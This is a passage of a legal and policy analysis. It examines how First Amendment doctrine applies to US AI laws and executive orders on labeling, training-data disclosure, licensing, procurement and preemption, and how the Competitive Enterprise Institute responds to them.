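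If a court nevertheless applied *Zauderer*, the government would probably win. The statement that a machine made the video is factual, and hardly anyone disputes it. It concerns the company's own product, unlike the notice about state services in *NIFLA*. It also does not address whether AI is dangerous, whereas Colorado ordered platforms to warn minors about the dangers of social media. NetChoice, a technology trade group, defeated that requirement, and AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* emphasizes that the platforms disputed the message. The remaining issue would be the burden, which depends on how much of the screen the notice occupies and for how long.

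The visible notice would probably fail strict scrutiny. Few viewers would mistake the shredder scene for news footage, so a label would prevent little deception, and anyone could check the machine-readable data to see where the video came from. Congress could require only the data, or limit visible labels to realistic scenes. The bill's separate rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as such looks safer, because it covers what a service tells its own users about itself and doesn't affect other people's work.

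Public Citizen thinks labels can survive even a demanding test. In its comment on the FCC proposal, it relies on *Citizens United* (2010), which upheld a requirement that televised election ads name who was responsible for them. The Court called disclosure less restrictive than broader limits on speech and reasoned that voters benefit from knowing who is addressing them. Public Citizen also cites a 1965 case in which an advertiser claimed to shave sandpaper in a shaving cream commercial but had used sand on plexiglass. The Court ruled that the commercial deceived viewers into thinking they were seeing the proof for themselves.

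Neither precedent settles the case of the woman's video. *Citizens United* concerned notices about who sponsored election ads, and an AI label, unlike those notices, might cast doubt on the pictures. Suppose a charity uses a synthetic voice to read accurate figures about hunger. A viewer who associates "AI-generated" with fakery may distrust the figures, and the charity would have to use part of a short advertisement to explain that they are true. The court that ruled on AB 2839 accepted a version of this objection for satire, where the disclaimer spoils the joke. For ordinary factual speech, the objection's strength depends on how viewers react to labels, and a court would want evidence of that.

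Public Citizen anticipated part of the problem and urged the FCC to require labels only for content that AI had wholly or mainly generated or significantly edited. It pointed out that Meta had changed its policy after lightly retouched photographs were labeled "Made with AI". A narrow definition would protect a photographer who removes a speck of dust, but not the charity, because its narration is entirely synthetic even though it is honest.

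### Reports about models

A California law required social media companies to report on how they handled categories of posts chosen by the state. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the requirement. The judges held that the reports were not commercial speech, because companies had to address hate speech, racism, misinformation and other politically charged subjects, so they applied strict scrutiny. But they suggested that a state could require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

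California's AB 2013 requires developers that offer generative AI in the state to post a summary of their training data, including its general sources, approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. xAI sued in late December 2025, just before the law took effect. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

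*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains why the outcome differed from the X case. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products. xAI argued that California's real aim was to eliminate bias in training data, which would have made the law look more like the one X defeated. Bernal replied that the remark about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing in the statute required information about bias or was meant to steer a model's answers.

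California's victory was limited. Bernal declined to use the lenient *Zauderer* test because the case differed so much from the misleading advertising that gave rise to the test. He instead used *Central Hudson*, which allows a court to ask whether the state demanded more than it needed, and said it was too early to answer that question. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

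xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) records. In July California answered that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The appeal could decide whether judges in the western states may use *Zauderer* for AI disclosures that have nothing to do with correcting a deceptive advertisement.

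One of California's allies, the Knight First Amendment Institute, is itself a free-speech organization. In the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a fellow argues that the companies building AI should not also decide what the public learns about it. This argument treats the right to receive information as a reason for disclosure. CEI has made no known argument about AB 2013, but it joined the Reason Foundation and two other groups in a Supreme Court brief in *NetChoice v. Paxton*, as Certpool's *Certiorari Granted* shows. That case was the Texas half of *Moody*, and the state's law also required platforms to explain each removal.

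Two newer laws require more judgment from developers than AB 2013 does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce serious risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

A safety framework that describes the tests a company already runs resembles the existing policies that the judges in the X case thought a state could make companies publish. A risk assessment is harder to classify. The Ninth Circuit blocked another California law, on children's online safety, because it made businesses give opinions about the risk of exposing children to harmful content. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, such as an AI system contributing to more than 50 deaths, and not the ideas users may encounter. That should help the state. But experts disagree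 about AI catastrophes, and the Ninth Circuit has rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.

The comparison with glyphosate is limited because that warning made companies repeat the government's view of their product, while SB 53 lets a developer publish its own view, including that the risk is small. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about products and to avoid making companies adopt the state's framing of a contested issue. SB 53 would be easiest to defend if California read it that way and did not punish developers for conclusions it disliked.

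### Liability for what a company tells the public

A company that publishes a safety framework may later have to answer for it in court. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the jury had found 43,899,720 willful violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have totaled about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it.

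The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) responded in November with Alex Reinauer's *New Mexico’s infinite money glitch* (2026), which describes Meta's penalty as one for "purported violations" involving the company's public statements about content moderation and data practices. The subtitle, "Cashing in on the First Amendment", shows that CEI sees a free-speech problem. In a Cato Institute post, *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty*, Inserra (2026) predicts that platforms will protect themselves by promising less and removing more of what users write.

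AI developers make the same kinds of promises about what their chatbots will refuse to do, how they test new models and what happens to users' conversations. No company can keep a promise about a chatbot's behavior perfectly, so a state that treated every failure as a deception could collect enormous sums. Developers might respond with vaguer promises and more cautious chatbots. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would make it harder for developers to stay silent, but they could still fill their frameworks with generalities.

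In the New Mexico case, however, the jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The First Amendment gives little protection to a company that knowingly deceives customers about its product. An AI developer that falsely claimed to have run a safety test would have a weak defense, whether it made the claim in an advertisement or in a report the state required.

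CEI would have a stronger case if it objected to how violations were counted, which turned 26 lies into nearly 44 million violations. But that objection fits the constitutional limits on excessive fines better than the First Amendment, and legislators can address it by capping penalties. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

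## The case against licensing, government steering of models and state-by-state rules

A government can influence an AI model's answers without banning or labeling any of them. It can require developers to get permission before releasing a model, buy only models whose answers it likes, or penalize developers whose models produce biased results. CEI objects to much of this, but it usually argues from economics or from limits on government power. It mentions speech mostly in passing, even where a First Amendment argument would help.

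### Licensing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It prioritizes the cyber defense of government computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also creates a process for developers of the most capable models to work with the government before releasing them widely. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, noted that the process is voluntary and said it hoped that would not change.

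CEI responded the same day in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. Crews wrote that the order "correctly rejects formal licensing and preclearance of AI models", but he worried that officials would favor certain companies as "trusted partners" and that cooperation on cybersecurity would become industrial policy, in which the government steers an industry's development. Melugin was glad that the order did not make licensing mandatory but thought it left room for overreach. Crews argued from competition and limits on government power, and Melugin from innovation and American competitiveness, but neither made a First Amendment argument.

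This is surprising, because CEI makes the same argument about television. It warns in the summary of one of its articles on the FCC that "Vague licensing standards give Washington leverage over broadcasters' speech". If officials can use vague standards to punish a station for a comedian's jokes, they could also use them to punish a developer for its chatbot's answers about the president.

If Congress required companies to get a federal office's approval before releasing an advanced model, a challenger would first have to persuade a court that the model or its outputs involve someone's speech rights. The easiest to invoke would be the public's right to receive information. The rule would then look like a prior restraint, because it would keep lawful answers from the public until an official had approved the model. If the office could refuse any model it considered "unsafe", the challenger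 could also argue that officials had too much discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a mayor's broad power over newsrack permits even though the paper had never applied for one. The Court feared that publishers would censor themselves to please the mayor.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes a similar argument using China as its example. China's government began with a registration system for AI services that was meant to be light, but regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology, which turned registration into licensing. The comparison is imperfect because American companies could challenge a refusal before independent judges. Still, a developer that needs approval for its next model may not want to sue the office that grants it.

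The government would have a good reply if it wrote the license narrowly. In *Lakewood*, the Court distinguished permits to distribute newspapers from building permits, which a newspaper may need but which have little to do with expression. An AI license would look more like a building permit if the licensing office tested only whether a model could, for example, break into a power company's network by itself. The license would be harder to defend if the office tested whether a model could explain how to culture a dangerous virus, because examiners would be judging the content of its answers.

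Even then the government might win. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The best argument for reviewing a model before release is that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it later. A license that covered only a few catastrophic capabilities, with clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a court, would have a fair chance of surviving, but one that let officials consider bias or misinformation would probably fail.

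The June order requires no license, so a free-speech challenge to the voluntary process would need evidence of coercion. The Supreme Court found coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable but reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Crews came close to this point when he warned that voluntary collaboration could become "an unofficial system of AI governance", but he worried that the government would favor some firms over others, not that it would suppress speech.

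### Colorado's law and xAI's suit

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, a law on AI systems that help make important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and education. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that developers and the businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory treatment. Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and its risks of discrimination.

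xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that it would have to change its training data and its models' standing instructions to suit the state, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's complaint that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The company also argued that the law was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

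Suppose an employer buys a program that scores job applicants from 1 to 100, and it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. xAI could argue that a score is information and therefore speech, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling data about doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. But the Court reaffirmed its "White Applicants Only" reasoning in the same opinion. Colorado was likewise regulating hiring, and a developer could still publish any opinion about women and work.

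xAI has a better argument about general-purpose models. If an employer screens applicants with the model behind Grok, xAI's chatbot, a change to the model's training could also alter what Grok tells everyone else about politics or history. The requirement to disclose risks of discrimination was vulnerable too, like other mandatory risk assessments.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24 but relied only on equal protection. It argued that companies would have to discriminate by race or sex to avoid liability for unintended disparities. It also argued that the law allowed deliberate discrimination by exempting systems used only to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Neither argument depends on whether AI outputs are speech. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join equal-protection suits about race or sex, which may explain the choice.

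No court decided whether SB 24-205 violated the First Amendment. The judge granted a pause that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly requested, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. TechFreedom's Andy Jung nevertheless counted the case as a victory for the department in a commentary for WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, and wrote that the court had fully blocked enforcement.

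On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires transparency and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged and may make some or all of the company's claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills 2026) reports that the suit was still open in October, with enforcement suspended. xAI can seek an injunction once the state finishes writing its rules.

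Crews has made a complaint about federal policy much like xAI's. In CEI's *Trump’s AI order*, he accused the Biden administration of trying to "bake in ideological bias standards" and of extending the administrative state's reach over "speech, markets, employment policy, and innovation". He mentioned speech as one item in that list and made no constitutional argument about it.

### The government as a customer

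In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the administration was itself inserting an ideological perspective into federal purchasing.

CEI's first reaction was mostly favorable. In *Trump's AI Action Plan*, Crews called "purging federal procurement of ideological bias" a step in the right direction but worried about federal funding and control of AI. Melugin called the removal of "woke" features reasonable but asked which officials would separate bias from "minority opinion, skepticism, or preference", and how.

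By March 2026 Crews shared her concern. Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a 391-page draft bill that would require the White House budget office to enforce "Unbiased AI Principles" in federal contracting. Crews objected in CEI's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* that this "effectively nationalizes contested judgments about bias and speech". He recalled that Biden's Disinformation Governance Board, a short-lived body in the Department of Homeland Security, had also considered itself unbiased.

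Crews could defend the change by saying that a statute is more permanent than an executive order. But his objection applies equally to the 2025 order, which also lets officials decide what counts as neutral. He has criticized both parties' AI plans, but his examples of how officials might abuse these powers usually involve a future progressive administration. CEI's broadcasting work is more evenhanded, since it opposes what a Republican FCC is doing now.

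Courts would probably accept much of the 2025 order, because the government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, it is choosing how to communicate with veterans, and it may insist on accurate answers without political commentary. The developer can decline the contract and still sell a different chatbot to everyone else, which it could not do if a law imposed the same standard on every chatbot.

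The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their political speech, in a case about a trash hauler who had criticized a Kansas county's officials. In 2013 it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement reached beyond the work the government was paying for. The federal government may therefore specify the chatbot it buys but may not use the contract to control what the company's other chatbots tell the public. A company might use one model for all its customers to save money, and a court would then have to ask whether the government had demanded that the company do so.

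Crews objects to the government using its purchasing power to steer the industry, whether or not a court would find a First Amendment violation. He does not rely on these cases.

### Truthful outputs

The FTC's role raises a similar problem about who decides what is true. In December 2025 Trump ordered the agency to issue a policy statement on state laws that "require alterations to truthful outputs", according to EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation*. The reasoning is that accurate answers mislead consumers once a state makes a developer change them to avoid unequal results. The administration hopes that the federal ban on deceptive business practices therefore overrides the state law.

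The agency missed its March deadline and released its proposal on AI accuracy in July. The proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Developers gain freedom to decide what their models say if the FTC only displaces state laws, but the agency becomes a regulator of content if it also punishes answers it considers untruthful. It can act against a company that lies about its chatbot's accuracy. But if it punished a chatbot's account of a war or an election, officials would be choosing between disputed accounts, and the First Amendment protects many false statements.

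Crews had warned of part of this danger in December. He accepted some federal action against state rules on model outputs, but said a later administration inclined toward "speech controls in model output" could exploit a federal disclosure standard the FCC was considering. In March he listed FTC audits for viewpoint discrimination, another part of Blackburn's draft, among the new federal powers he opposed. These are among CEI's clearest statements about speech and AI, although he presents them as reasons to limit agencies and cites no First Amendment doctrine.

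### Preemption

CEI wants Congress to override most state AI laws. When Trump signed the December order, Melugin based her argument on interstate commerce, as CEI had in its October comment. She said in CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness* that 50 sets of rules would hurt American companies competing with China. In January 2026 she signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, a coalition letter to Congress. The signers said that conflicting state laws raise prices, weaken national security and burden startups more than large firms. They asked for temporary preemption while Congress wrote a national framework, and they did not mention free speech.

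Crews prefers "clean preemption" to a national framework. Under this approach, Congress would block state laws without adding much regulation of its own, though he thinks it is probably unattainable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes a legal obstacle, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate on a subject and must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Congress might get around this by giving developers a federal right to build and release models. The Court has explained the preemption clause of the 1978 airline deregulation law in roughly this way, as giving airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules.

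Preemption and the First Amendment can both defeat a state law, but only preemption requires Congress to act. If a state forbids chatbots to criticize the governor, a court can strike the law down under the First Amendment, which also bars Congress from enacting the same ban. If a state makes data centers report their electricity use, a free-speech claim would probably fail, but Congress could displace the requirement under its power over interstate commerce, and could later let the states regulate again.

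Preemption can leave speech less protected if Congress replaces 50 state laws with one federal restriction. Melugin raised this risk when House members were reportedly considering combining preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, which CEI opposes. In CEI's *Preempting state-level AI regulation shouldn’t come at the expense of speech rights*, she said that Americans should not lose their "constitutional right to speech" in exchange for preemption. Here CEI uses free speech to limit what it would accept in exchange for preemption, rather than to argue for preemption.

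Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A more modest draft bill, the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would block state rules on developing models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use AI, according to WLF. An executive order cannot do as much, because it can override a state law only if that law conflicts with an existing federal one. LawAI, a legal research group, expected the Justice Department to find few such conflicts.

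Critics on the left and the right object that preemption takes decisions away from states. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that large companies could still tell Washington what they want, while state representatives could do nothing for their constituents. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, Jipping and Malcolm (2025) called federalism a critical safeguard for liberty and hoped that Trump would respect it. Crews concedes some of this. He values states as laboratories and notes that people can leave a badly governed state much more easily than they can escape a bad federal rule.

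The federalism objection is weak against a First Amendment claim because states have no right to experiment with censorship. CEI could therefore challenge a state's ban on political answers from AI without asking Congress to take power from the states. But it would need federal preemption to stop state rules on things like hiring tools or power use, which may be costly without restricting anyone's speech.

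### "Misalignment by design"

In CEI's *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews warns of "misalignment by design", which he defines as "the deliberate entanglement of government power with private enterprise". The term plays on "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Crews was responding to an OpenAI plan that calls for new public institutions, research funding and a fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. He thinks a government that finances, buys and regulates AI will make it serve political goals, and he considers this a greater danger than AI systems that escape their developers' control.

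Free speech is a small part of this argument. Crews devotes one passage to a House Judiciary Committee report alleging that federal agencies pressured technology companies over speech about COVID-19 and elections and used AI to censor it. He concludes that AI governance can easily become an instrument of control. He also worries about surveillance, favoritism toward certain companies, military uses and a larger welfare state. The allegations give some reason to worry about censorship, but they do not show that government involvement is more dangerous than technical failure.

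The First Amendment would not prohibit most of what Crews fears. In a later CEI post, *Misalignment by design*, he argues that subsidies and government purchases are forms of regulation, but courts generally let the government decide what to fund and buy. His remedies are therefore political. He wants Congress to ban AI subsidies and public-private partnerships, reduce the government's own use of AI, and protect "dissident speech of all kinds", though he does not explain how a statute would protect such speech. Congress could start by forbidding officials to threaten AI companies over their chatbots' lawful answers, which would not require a court to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.
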